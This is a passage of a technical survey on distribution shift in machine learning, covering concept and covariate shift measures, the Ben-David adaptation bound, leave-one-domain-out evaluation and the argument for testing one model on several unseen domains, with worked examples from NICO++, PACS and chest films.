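According to the table, any predictor that is perfect on the source domains of PACS must misclassify at least 21% of the target pictures. But people make very few mistakes when naming the object in a photograph, painting, cartoon or sketch, so human judgement is a single rule that works on all four domains, which the bound appears to rule out.

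The theorem is correct, so the problem must be in the measurements. Zhang and colleagues don't know the labelling rules f_S and f_T, so they train one network on the source and another on the target and use these instead. If the source contains photographs and paintings and the target contains sketches, the source network may do badly on the sketches. It will then disagree with the target network about them, and the metric counts this disagreement as concept shift. If the target network is accurate, the disagreement is roughly the source network's error on the target, which the metric should help to explain.

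This is again the problem of undefined P(Y|X). A source of photographs and paintings does not determine f_S for sketches, so the source network's extrapolations are used in its place. For this reason, Chen and Xia list the NICO++ term among the ill-defined measures of concept shift.

Trained networks can also disagree when nothing has shifted. In experiments by Byrd and Lipton, networks that differed only in their random starting point disagreed on 22% of new photographs of cats and dogs. The NICO++ estimates of 0.152 and 0.192 could consist largely of this kind of disagreement, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the datasets and training differ.

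The estimates of covariate shift, by contrast, are probably far too low. According to an earlier version of the paper, *NICO++* (2022), Zhang and colleagues trained two networks to disagree as much as possible on one domain and as little as possible on the other. Training may not find the pair with the largest gap between the two rates of disagreement, so the estimate may fall below the true value. The same version shows that, for two classes, the discrepancy equals 2a − 1, where a is the best accuracy at telling the two domains apart. By this formula, a value of 0.325 for PACS means that no network can tell source pictures from target pictures more than 66% of the time, which is hard to believe when the pictures differ in style. A network that told them apart 99% of the time would put M_cov at 0.98 or more, and the bounds would then allow any target error from 0 to 1.

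It still makes sense to keep concept shift small in a benchmark for unseen domains, because no method can be expected to guess that a category means something different in a new domain. The best evidence that NICO++ does this is that its annotators applied the same 80 categories in every domain. PACS would probably meet that standard too.

### Splitting a loss of accuracy

Developers may care less about the size of a shift than about the damage it does to their model. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a model's loss of accuracy into a part due to the inputs and a part due to P(Y|X). To compare P(Y|X) fairly, they use only inputs that are reasonably common in both domains. They define a shared distribution, C, which gives most weight to such inputs:

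C(x) ∝ P_S(x)·P_T(x) / (P_S(x) + P_T(x))

Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the model's error rates on input x in the source and in the target. The rise in error from source to target is then the sum of three changes:

1. The inputs change from the source's to the shared distribution, with error rates r_S. This part is large if the inputs that both domains share are harder than the source's usual ones.
2. The error rates change from r_S to r_T, with inputs from the shared distribution. This part measures the effect of a change in P(Y|X).
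3. The inputs change from the shared distribution to the target's, with error rates r_T. This part is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

For example, suppose a model reads three kinds of chest film:

| Kind of film | Share at source | Share at target | Share in C | Error rate at source | Error rate at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
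| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Blurred | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The overall error rate rises by 17.75 percentage points, from 9.75% at the source to 27.5% at the target. About 3.4 points come from harder shared inputs, 7.9 from the change in P(Y|X) and 6.4 from inputs that were rare at the source.

The split depends partly on which distribution we choose to average over. If we average the change in error rates over the source's films instead of the shared distribution, P(Y|X) accounts for 5.5 points. If we use the target's films, it accounts for 9.0. Both alternatives fail when the supports differ, so Cai and colleagues use a shared distribution. They report that other reasonable choices of shared distribution led to similar conclusions in their experiments.

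The method estimates the parts by first training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. With equal numbers of each, every source example is weighted by the probability that it came from the target, and every target example by the probability that it came from the source. These weights are probabilities, so they can't grow arbitrarily large as importance weights can. The method still needs some inputs that can't be confidently assigned to either domain, and two hospitals whose films a network can tell apart 99.9% of the time would have very few of them. It also needs labelled target examples, though fewer than training a new model would.

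Cai and colleagues checked the method on US census data, where they could create shifts of a known kind. Their model predicted whether a person had a job:

| Shift that they created | Main source of the loss | Remedy | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in West Virginia without data on education, used in Maryland | P(Y\|X) | Add education as an input | 61% | 70% |
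| Trained only on people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | Inputs rare or absent in the source | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
| Trained on data with too many people aged 25 or under, used on everyone | Change in inputs, with more of it on shared inputs | Reweight the existing data | 69% | 80% |

In each case, the method identified the right kind of shift, and the matching remedy worked. We don't know how much the other remedies would have helped, so the results are better evidence for the diagnosis than for the choice of remedy.

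They also applied the method to satellite images, with a model trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 and later. This time they used each network's own features as the inputs. With ordinary training, most of the loss came from a change in the distribution of the features. With DANN, less of the loss came from that change and much more came from a change in P(Y|features). DANN was no more accurate overall than ordinary training, as the earlier argument about matched features would suggest. The main kind of shift therefore depended on the network, even though the images and labels were the same.

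The P(Y|X) part can be large even when the model still gives the best possible answers. Suppose the chance of pneumonia for a certain kind of X-ray falls from 0.9 to 0.6. A model that answers yes is now wrong 40% of the time instead of 10%, and the decomposition attributes all 30 points to the change in P(Y|X). But yes is still the best answer, so the model's regret is zero and retraining can't help. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) makes this distinction in a simulation that compares predictors learned from the source with the best possible predictors for the target. The accuracy of both changes with the shift, because the target itself becomes easier or harder to predict, so only the gap between them measures how much accuracy a better model could recover.

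### How common each shift is

The best-known count for real tables comes from *On the need for a language describing distribution shifts* (Liu, Wang, Cui and Namkoong, 2023), which studied natural shifts, such as those between US states, in five tabular datasets. The paper applied the decomposition by Cai and colleagues to 169 source-target pairs and found that changes in P(Y|X) were the main cause of lost accuracy in most of them. This mattered because much adaptation research had assumed covariate shift. Shifts in tabular data had also received little attention, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which names only one earlier benchmark that includes them as a notable exception.

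The result indicates which shift accounts for more of the loss when accuracy falls, but it is less informative about how often each shift occurs. Covariate shift may be present in nearly every pair and do little harm. The same state can appear in many pairs, so the 169 pairs provide less evidence than 169 independent cases would. Some of the loss attributed to P(Y|X) may also be unavoidable for any model, because some targets may be harder to predict.

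Later work on tabular data by Zeng and colleagues is consistent with this result, though it doesn't provide an independent count. Labelled target examples helped most on the pairs where P(Y|X) had changed most, as we would expect if those changes were real. But Zeng and colleagues also took their tasks from US census data, and Namkoong worked on both the decomposition and the count. A similar count by other researchers, with data from other countries and fields, would be useful.

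The usual view is that covariate shift dominates in images, and there are good reasons to expect them to differ from tabular data. A clear photograph of a dog contains everything needed to label it, while a row of census data omits much of what determines a person's income, so unrecorded variables can change the relation between the recorded inputs and income. Annotators also label photographs by looking at them and can apply the same definition in every domain, whereas the relation between a person's recorded inputs and their income or job depends on local wages, laws and employers.

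Part of the difference may come from how researchers measure the shifts. A census table has a limited number of columns, and many people in West Virginia and Maryland have the same age, sex and marital status, so researchers can compare outcomes for nearly identical inputs. Two photographs from different domains are almost never that similar, which leaves little shared data for detecting a change in P(Y|X). The decomposition would then attribute most of the loss to unfamiliar inputs, even if P(Y|X) had also changed. We can rule out such a change for everyday objects because we know what the labels mean, but we often can't for other images.

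Medical images probably resemble census tables more than photographs of dogs, because a chest film doesn't contain the whole diagnosis and hospitals can differ in how they decide on a label. It therefore seems safer to predict the kind of shift from how the labels arise than from whether the inputs are images or tables. A team preparing a model for unseen hospitals has to rely on such reasoning, because measuring covariate shift requires inputs from the target hospitals, and measuring concept shift requires labels as well. The team can measure the shifts between hospitals it already has data from, but must then judge whether the next hospital will differ from them in the same way.

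## From one known target to several unseen ones

In the classic setup for domain adaptation, developers have labelled examples from one source and unlabelled inputs from one target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and adapted for a new user who has not yet marked any messages as spam. They also proved the best-known guarantee for this setup, an upper limit on a rule's error on the target.

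### The Ben-David bound

Let H be the class of rules that the developers choose from, such as all linear classifiers. With two labels and zero-one loss, every rule h in H satisfies

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

- R_S(h) is the source error, which developers can estimate from held-out source examples.
- ½ d(S,T) is the discrepancy distance that NICO++ also uses for covariate shift: the largest gap, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and on target inputs. Developers can estimate it without labels.
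- λ is the best joint error, the smallest value of R_S + R_T that any single rule in H can reach.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that reaches λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree is at most ½ d(S,T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most R_S(h) + R_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

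For example, suppose each chest film has a severity score, and H contains every rule of the form "positive if the score is above t". Source scores range evenly from 0 to 6 and target scores from 2 to 8. The distance term is 1/3, because the rules with t = 0 and t = 2 disagree on a third of the source films and on none of the target films. Doctors at the source call a film positive if its score is above 3, so the rule with t = 3 makes no mistakes there. Its target error depends on what the target's doctors call positive:

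| Positive at the target | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Score above 5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Score below 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The source data and the target inputs are the same in all three rows. Developers can calculate the first two terms of the bound, 0 and 1/3, but they can't tell which row applies without target labels. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* finds a similar term in the other main bounds of this type and calls it "nonestimable".

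A small λ means that one rule in H works well on both domains, but a large λ doesn't show that P(Y|X) has changed, because noise also raises λ. When the second clinic chose its patients by test result, P(Y|X) stayed the same, but the lowest possible error rates were 10% at the first clinic and 25.6% at the second, so λ was 0.356. λ can also be large because H is too simple. Partovi Nia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical Challenges in Deep Learning*, present the result as a bound for covariate shift, but Ben-David and colleagues say they don't assume identical labelling in the two domains.

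Partovi Nia and colleagues also note that such bounds are hard to verify and often vacuous, and the original experiments support this. Ben-David and colleagues predicted whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other products as sources. They assumed λ was negligible, which is plausible because most words of praise mean the same thing for any product. Sources further from the target gave higher target errors, consistent with the theory. But for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above 1/2, so the bound allowed errors worse than guessing.

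Even that figure leaves out the uncertainty in estimating the distance. For m unlabelled inputs from each domain, the full theorem adds

4 √( (2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m )

where v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. The review classifiers had v = 1,601. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 9.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. Getting it below 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain.

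The bound has still influenced the design of methods, since it suggests making the input distributions more alike while keeping source error low. This can backfire by raising λ, which depends on the features the rules use. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the best joint error was much higher on DANN features than on features from an ordinary pre-trained network.

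### Relaxing the setup

Developers with several sources can choose how much weight to give each. Suppose one hospital's severity scores range evenly from 0 to 4, another's from 4 to 8, and the target's from 0 to 8. The distance from either source to the target is 0.5, but an equal mixture of the two matches the target exactly. Ben-David and colleagues extend their bound to such mixtures. But the best weights depend on the target's inputs, so developers with no target data can't choose them this way.

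Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, object that developers have to repeat the adaptation for each new target. In their example of blood analysis, each patient is a separate domain, so a laboratory would have to adapt its classifier for every patient. They want a method that learns from many past patients and works on new ones without retraining.

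These setups differ in the number of sources, the number of targets and what developers know about the targets:

| Setting | Labelled training data | Target data available in training | What the test scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic domain adaptation | One source | Inputs from one target | One model on the target it was adapted to |
| Several sources, one known target | Several sources | Inputs from one target | One model on the target it was adapted to |
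| Several known targets | One or more sources | Inputs from every target | Usually a separate adapted model for each target |
| One unseen target | Usually several sources | None | One model on one new domain |
| Several unseen targets for one model | Several sources | None | The same model on each new domain |
| One source, several unseen targets | One source | None | The same model on each new domain |

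The last setting is usually called single domain generalization. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, define it as learning from one labelled source to perform well on each of several unseen targets. They try to make up for the missing sources by using an image generator to produce training pictures in other styles. This can widen the range of inputs, but developers have to assume the original labels are still correct for the generated pictures.

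### Leave-one-domain-out

Many image collections have only a few domains, so researchers often use each one in turn as the unseen target, a procedure called leave-one-domain-out. PACS, for example, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each of these domains, researchers train a separate model on the other three and test it on the one left out. They usually report the four scores and their average.

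Each of the four scores comes from testing a different model on its single unseen target. If a team then trains a final model on all four domains, none of the scores measures that fifth model.

The average can therefore differ from the performance of any one model. Suppose the same kind of film means pneumonia with probability 0.9 at hospital A, 0.6 at B and 0.3 at C. A model that predicts p when the true probability is P has an expected squared loss of (p − P)² + P(1 − P). The second part is unavoidable, so the regret is (p − P)². If each model is trained on equal numbers of these films from two hospitals, it learns to predict the average of their probabilities:

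| Trained on | Prediction | Regret at A | Regret at B | Regret at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.45 | **0.2025** | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.09 | **0** | 0.09 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | **0.2025** |

Leave-one-domain-out measures only the figures in bold, which average 0.135. The three models' averages over all the hospitals are 0.0825, 0.06 and 0.0825. The model that scores 0 at B happens to predict the right probability there but is wrong at both hospitals it was trained on, so its score doesn't show that the method generalizes perfectly to B.

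Leave-one-domain-out is still a reasonable way to compare training methods when domains are scarce. To test one model on several unseen targets, researchers have to hold out several domains at once, which leaves fewer for training. With PACS, for example, they could train on two domains and test the same model on the other two.

### What one predictor can do for several targets

Let R_k(h) be the risk of predictor h on target k, and let R_k* be the lowest risk that any allowed predictor can reach there. Since R_k(h) is at least R_k* on every target,

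min over h of max over k of R_k(h) ≥ max over k of R_k*

A single predictor's worst-case risk across the targets is therefore at least the largest of the lowest risks achievable on each target separately. If the best model for one hospital is wrong 20% of the time there, no model for all hospitals can have a worst-case error below 20%. The two risks can be equal, but the worst-case risk is higher if the targets need different predictors.

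If all the targets share P(Y|X) and the model class contains the Bayes predictor, that predictor is the best one for every target and so has zero regret on all of them, however many there are and however much their inputs differ. Developers may still be unable to find it if some targets contain inputs that the source lacks.

When P(Y|X) differs between targets, there may be no single predictor that is optimal on all of them. Suppose that, for some input x, P(Y=1|x) is 0.9 in one target and 0.3 in another. The best predictions under squared loss are 0.9 and 0.3. A model whose only input is x must make the same prediction in both targets, and predicting 0.6 gives a regret of 0.09 on each. Moving the prediction toward either probability lowers the regret on that target but raises it on the other, so 0.6 gives the smallest worst-case regret, which unlimited training data and a larger model would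 not reduce.

Zero-one loss can make the conflict more severe. Answering "yes" is wrong 10% of the time in the first target and 70% in the second, while answering "no" is wrong 90% and 30% of the time. Choosing the best answer separately for each target gives error rates of 10% and 30%, but using either answer in both gives an error rate of at least 70% in one of them. Under this loss, concept shift prevents a single predictor from being best everywhere only if it changes the best answer. If the probability of "yes" fell from 0.9 to only 0.6, "yes" would still be the best answer in both targets.

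A model that is too simple also loses accuracy under covariate shift, as Muandet and colleagues note. In the earlier three-point example, where y = x², the best straight line for one input distribution had an error of 0.1895 on that distribution and 0.488 on the other. If both distributions are now targets, the best single line is y = 2x − 0.45, with an error of 0.2475 on each. This loss of accuracy comes from restricting the model to straight lines, and a quadratic model would avoid it.

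A predictor can sometimes avoid the conflict between targets by using a sample of unlabelled inputs from the same domain along with each individual input. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) develop a method of this kind, first published in 2011, in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*. They apply it to the blood analysis problem that Muandet and colleagues later used, in which a machine measures several properties of each cell in a patient's blood and an expert marks the cells of a certain type, such as lymphocytes. The boundaries between cell types vary between patients, but the expert can find them by looking at plots of all the patient's cells. The method is meant to learn how the right boundaries depend on this overall pattern, so that it can find them for a new patient without retraining.

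Blanchard and colleagues prove that if P(X) determines P(Y|X), the best rule of this kind matches the Bayes predictor on almost every domain. In the example, the rule can predict 0.9 in one target and 0.3 in the other if their input distributions differ, but it must give the same prediction in both if they don't. The method also needs a sample of target inputs before it can make predictions, so it doesn't suit diagnosing a new hospital's first patient.

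### Average, worst-case and quantile objectives

A predictor has a separate risk on each target, so developers need some way to combine these risks before they can say which predictor is best. Suppose a team compares three predictors for use in a large population of hospitals. The first two come from an example by Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*:

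| Predictor | Error rates across hospitals | Average error | Worst error | Highest error after excluding the worst 10% of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 at all of them | 0.30 | **0.30** | 0.30 |
| Second | 0 at half, 0.50 at half | **0.25** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.27 at 95%, 0.90 at 5% | 0.302 | 0.90 | **0.27** |

Each predictor is best by one of the three measures. Ordinary training on data pooled equally from all hospitals would produce the second predictor, because it minimizes average error.

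The average objective assumes that future domains come from the same distribution over domains as past ones, or at least that developers know how to weight them. It also allows good results in one domain to offset bad results in another. This makes sense for a company that cares about the total number of mistakes, but less sense for a patient whose local hospital is one where the model does no better than chance. Dwork and colleagues point out that an average error of 0.25 could mean no mistakes in three quarters of the domains and only mistakes in the rest.

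The worst-case objective doesn't require probabilities for the domains, but developers have to say which domains are possible. If they allow every joint distribution, no predictor can do well in the worst case, since some target always has the opposite labels. In *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) aim to minimize the worst-case risk over all possible domains, but their theory restricts these to covariate shift. In their example of tissue images, lighting and staining differ between hospitals, but the same cells get the same diagnosis. Another common restriction is that every future domain is a mixture of the training domains. The risk on a mixture is an average of the risks on its parts, so it can't exceed the worst risk on the training domains. But this restriction excludes a hospital with a new type of scanner.

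Minimizing worst-case risk can also give too much weight to domains where accurate prediction is impossible. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, predicting 0.6 gives squared-loss risks of 0.18 and 0.30, with a regret of 0.09 on each target. Predicting 0.5 lowers the worst-case risk to 0.25 but changes the regrets to 0.16 and 0.04. Accuracy on the first target falls because labels in the second are noisier. Developers who want to treat the targets evenly may prefer to minimize worst-case regret, although this requires estimating the lowest risk attainable on each target.

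A quantile objective ignores the small share of domains where a predictor does worst. Dwork and colleagues require an error of at most τ in all but a share γ of domains. With τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the first and third predictors both qualify. Like the average, this objective assumes a distribution over domains, but it treats an error far above τ the same as one slightly above it, so the third predictor's 90% error rate at 5% of hospitals doesn't disqualify it. This objective seems a good compromise if the hospitals where a model fails can find out quickly and stop using it.

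The average and quantile objectives are both hard to apply when the available domains are not a random sample. For example, photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches are not a random sample of image styles, and hospitals that share data may differ systematically from those that don't.

### How many training domains are enough

Blanchard and colleagues treat domains as random draws from a distribution over domains, with examples then drawn at random from each domain. They prove that their method's average error tends to the best possible as the number of domains and the number of examples in each one grow. *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression* (2023) concludes that we can hope for a small target error on average if there are enough source samples and each is large. But developers can't tell from convergence in the limit whether ten domains are enough or ten thousand are needed.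 *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019), which extended the method to more than two classes, left better bounds on the number of domains to future work.

Suppose a team has 1,000 candidate rules and keeps one whose error is at most 0.3 at each of n randomly chosen hospitals. If a rule fails, meaning its error is above 0.3, at more than 10% of all hospitals, it has a probability of at most 0.9ⁿ of passing at all n. The probability that at least one such rule passes is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 94. With only three training hospitals, the same argument can exclude only rules that fail at more than 96% of hospitals, however many films each of the three provides.

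This argument doesn't work for infinitely many candidate rules, such as all linear classifiers. Dwork and colleagues replace the number of rules with the domain shattering dimension, which measures the extent to which rules can have low error in some domains and high error in others. The definition uses an error threshold τ and a margin α. The rules in H shatter a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some rule has an error below τ − α in every domain of the first group and above τ in every domain of the second. Either group may be empty. The domain shattering dimension is the size of the largest set that H can shatter.

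For example, let τ be 0.3 and α be 0.1, and suppose H contains four rules:

| Rule | Error at hospital A | Error at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

These rules succeed and fail in every combination, so they shatter A and B, and the dimension is 2. We can't tell from a rule's good results at A whether it will succeed at B. If we add a hospital C where every rule's error is within 0.1 of its error at A, no rule can have an error below 0.2 at A and above 0.3 at C. H therefore can't shatter any set that contains both A and C, and the dimension stays at 2. More generally, if a thousand hospitals fall into five groups and every rule's error varies by at most 0.1 within each group, the dimension is at most 5.

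The main result assumes that some rule in H has an error slightly below τ − α in every domain. The developers choose the rule whose largest error over the n training domains is smallest. If d is the domain shattering dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of all domains in which the chosen rule's error exceeds τ is at most a constant times

(d log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

The number of training domains needed is therefore roughly proportional to d/γ, apart from logarithmic factors. Dwork and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so no other method can do much better in general. The lower bound applies to a slightly stricter error threshold, and its proof adds a few artificial domains to the original family.

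They also show that d is at most a constant times v log(1/α), where v is the VC dimension. If developers can learn a class of rules from enough examples in one domain, they can therefore learn it in this sense from enough domains, as long as some rule in the class works in every domain. When the domains are similar, d can be much smaller than this limit.

This result is stronger than a guarantee about average error, and it requires no assumption about how the domains are related. But developers can't use it to calculate how many domains they need, because the domain shattering dimension is hard to compute, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge, and the bound has an unspecified constant. Substituting the VC dimension, which can be in the millions for a large neural network, could give an estimate of millions of domains. Developers may need far fewer if the domains are similar, but they would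 have to know that in advance or find out by testing.

### Several shifts within one target

The number of targets is separate from the number of ways each target differs from the source. Stanford is one target for a model trained at the NIH, even though its films differ in beam direction, how common edema is and how the labels were made. Ten hospitals that differ from the source only in their scanners are ten targets with one kind of shift. A test at Stanford gives one score for the combined effect of several shifts, while a test at the ten hospitals shows how much the effect of one kind of shift varies between hospitals.

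Pooling data from several targets creates a single target whose distribution is a mixture of theirs. If the two targets with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 contribute equally many films of this kind, the probability in the pooled data is 0.6. A model that predicts 0.6 has zero regret on the pooled target but a regret of 0.09 on each original target. Detecting the regret on the original targets from pooled data requires a record of which domain each film came from.

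Researchers also have some choice in how they divide data into domains. They can treat a hospital as one domain, or its emergency department and outpatient clinic as two. If the model will be used in both, separate scores show whether it works in each, while a single score for the hospital also depends on how many patients each department contributes.

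## The argument for testing one model on several unseen targets

Most researchers in image recognition still test each trained model on one unseen domain. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, follows leave-one-domain-out on its standard benchmarks. The argument for testing each model on several unseen domains has four premises:

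1. People use trained models on distributions that the developers don't know in advance.
2. It is easier to find settings that happen to suit one test domain than settings that happen to suit several.
3. A result on one domain gives no information about how much results vary between domains.
4. An average can hide large differences between domains, which are visible only if the same model has a separate score on each.

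In *NICO++*, Zhang and colleagues rely on the first and last of these. The second comes from *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), and the third is ordinary statistics.

### The NICO++ protocol

NICO++ has ten shared domains, so researchers can hold out several at once. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained on grass, water, rock, autumn, indoor and dim photographs, and tested the same network on sand, winter, outdoor and dark ones. They compared ordinary training with 15 methods meant to generalize better. Every network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, and was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent, averaged over three training runs.

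| Method | Sand | Winter | Outdoor | Dark | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.95 | 79.96 | 73.30 | 76.27 | 77.62 | 3.05 |
| SWAD | 82.71 | 81.92 | 76.15 | 77.20 | 79.50 | 2.86 |
| EoA | 82.30 | 81.63 | 75.02 | 78.83 | 79.45 | 2.87 |
| RSC | 80.07 | 80.22 | 76.67 | 76.14 | 78.27 | 1.88 |
| MMLD | 76.45 | 80.11 | 76.25 | 76.91 | 77.43 | 1.57 |
| Training on data from all four targets | 86.42 | 86.68 | 84.44 | 84.59 | 85.53 | 1.02 |

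SWAD averages a network's weights over many training steps, and EoA combines several networks averaged in a similar way. RSC hides the features the network relies on most, so it has to learn others. MMLD sorts the training images into its own groups instead of using the given domains.

### Known and unknown targets

Zhang and colleagues call leave-one-domain-out a compromise, because it tests each model on one distribution, while a model in use may be applied to many. This is a problem for a team that sells a chest-film model to hospitals it has never visited, but not for a hospital that builds a model for its own patients. That hospital has one known target, so its best test set is a labelled sample of its own films.

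Using one model everywhere can also lower accuracy. With a smaller network, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on data from all four targets and a separate model on each. The single model averaged 80.2% and the separate ones 83.8%, although each separate model had less training data. The separate models may have done better by learning how common each category is in their own domain. NICO++ has 364 photographs of penguins in winter and only 50 in the dark, so "penguin" is a better guess for an unclear winter photograph than for an unclear dark one.

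Medical researchers have noticed the same tradeoff. *From bedside to bench* describes a dilemma between tools that work in many places and tools that are accurate in each, and suggests updating or recalibrating a model for new populations, or developing separate versions. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* says that models will probably need some training at each site, especially for complex predictions from health records, and that this will probably matter less for simpler tasks such as classifying images.

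These are good reasons to adapt models locally, but a company still has to know whether the adaptation works. If it recalibrates its model at every hospital, it should test the whole procedure, including recalibration, at several hospitals. Even a single known target can drift, so *From bedside to bench* recommends repeating validation as populations and care practices evolve. The first premise therefore holds for many uses but not all, and developers who have one target and a steady supply of labels from it don't need the rest of the argument.

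### Choosing settings by looking at the test domain

Most protocols forbid oracle selection, which means choosing settings by their accuracy on the test domain. Yu and colleagues point out that information can still leak, because researchers who already know what works on a public test domain can narrow the range of settings before the official search. Leave-one-domain-out also allows different settings for each target, whereas a deployed model has only one set.

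To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues took six domains each from NICO++ and DomainNet, a large collection of pictures in different styles. They split each set of six into two groups of three, then trained on one group and tested on the other. They compared the accuracy of settings chosen by oracle selection with that of settings chosen on held-out source data. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, when they chose settings for one test domain at a time, for two together (averaged over all pairs) and for all three.

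| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The gain falls in every row, but it could not have risen. Consider three settings and two test domains:

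| Setting | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 72 | 78 | 75 |

A researcher who chooses separately for each domain reports 80 on A and 78 on B, an average of 79. One who has to use the same setting for both can report at most 75.5. If a_jk is the accuracy of setting j on domain k, then for any K domains

max over j of (1/K) Σ_k a_jk ≤ (1/K) Σ_k max over j of a_jk

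The left side is the best average any one setting achieves, and the right side is the average of the best results on each domain. The two are equal only if some setting is best on every domain. The same inequality implies that the gain for all three domains can't exceed the average gain for pairs. The experiment therefore measures only the size of the effect.

The gain is small in absolute terms. Averaged over the four rows, it falls from 0.66 points with one test domain to 0.42 with two and 0.35 with three. These falls of 36% and 47% are roughly what chance would produce. If a setting's luck on one domain were unrelated to its luck on another, and source data didn't help in choosing a setting, the gain would shrink in proportion to 1/√K for K test domains, by 29% for two and 42% for three. By the same rule, about a third of the original gain would remain even with ten test domains.

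Small gains can still change a ranking. On the older leaderboard that Yu and colleagues reproduce, ordinary training ranks sixth of ten methods with an average of 69.6, while the third-placed method has 70.2. Oracle selection could close that gap, and adding test domains would remove only about half of the advantage it gives. A strict rule against using target data should do more if people follow it. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* states such a rule for both training and the choice of settings.

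Selection may matter more on older datasets. Zhang and colleagues report that, for ordinary training, choosing with knowledge of the target added 2.66 points on PACS and 3.59 on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four sources, but only 0.39 on NICO++. They attribute the difference to NICO++'s smaller concept shift. NICO++ is also more than twenty times as large as PACS, and accuracy varies less from run to run on a large test set, so its size may explain part of the difference.

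### One domain is a sample of one

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the true test dataset for a generalised task*, proposes testing a model on a single unseen target. If the task is to describe how a program would run, developers could train the model on Python and test it on Java. Success would be good evidence that the model has learned something not specific to Python, which no amount of further testing on Python could show. Failure would refute the claim that it can do the task in any language. But success on Java wouldn't show that the model can handle Lisp.

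*CRUXEval-X* (2024) tests this kind of reasoning in 19 programming languages, using problems with matching content in each. A model trained only on Python solved at most 34.4% of the problems in any other language on the first attempt. Testing it only on its best other language would show that some of the ability transfers, but not how much worse the model does in the rest.

Suppose the test languages are a random sample and each test gives only success or failure. One success then shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model fails in at most 95% of languages. Three successes lower that limit to 63%, ten to 26% and eighteen to 15%.

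Performance varies enough between real domains to make testing on several of them worthwhile. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a system for detecting abnormal chest X-rays. Its specificity at one fixed cut-off ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. A team that tested it on only one of those datasets could have concluded that its false-positive rate was as low as 0% or as high as 43%.

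Comparisons between methods can also depend on the target. In the NICO++ table, RSC has the best outdoor accuracy of any method, 3.37 points above ordinary training, but on sand it is 0.88 points below ordinary training. A researcher who tested on only one of these targets would recommend or reject RSC depending on which one they chose.

SWAD is better than ordinary training on all four targets, by 1.76, 1.96, 2.85 and 0.93 points. The mean is 1.88 and the standard deviation 0.79. If the four domains were a random sample from a large population, and the differences were roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for the average advantage would be

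1.88 ± 3.18 × 0.79 / √4, or about 0.6 to 3.1 points

where 3.18 is the value from the t distribution for four observations. The same calculation for RSC gives −2.3 to 3.6, so the four targets don't show whether RSC helps on average. For differences that vary as much as SWAD's, the margin depends on the number of test domains as follows:

| Test domains | Margin on the average advantage, in points |
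|---|---|
| 1 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 0.4 |

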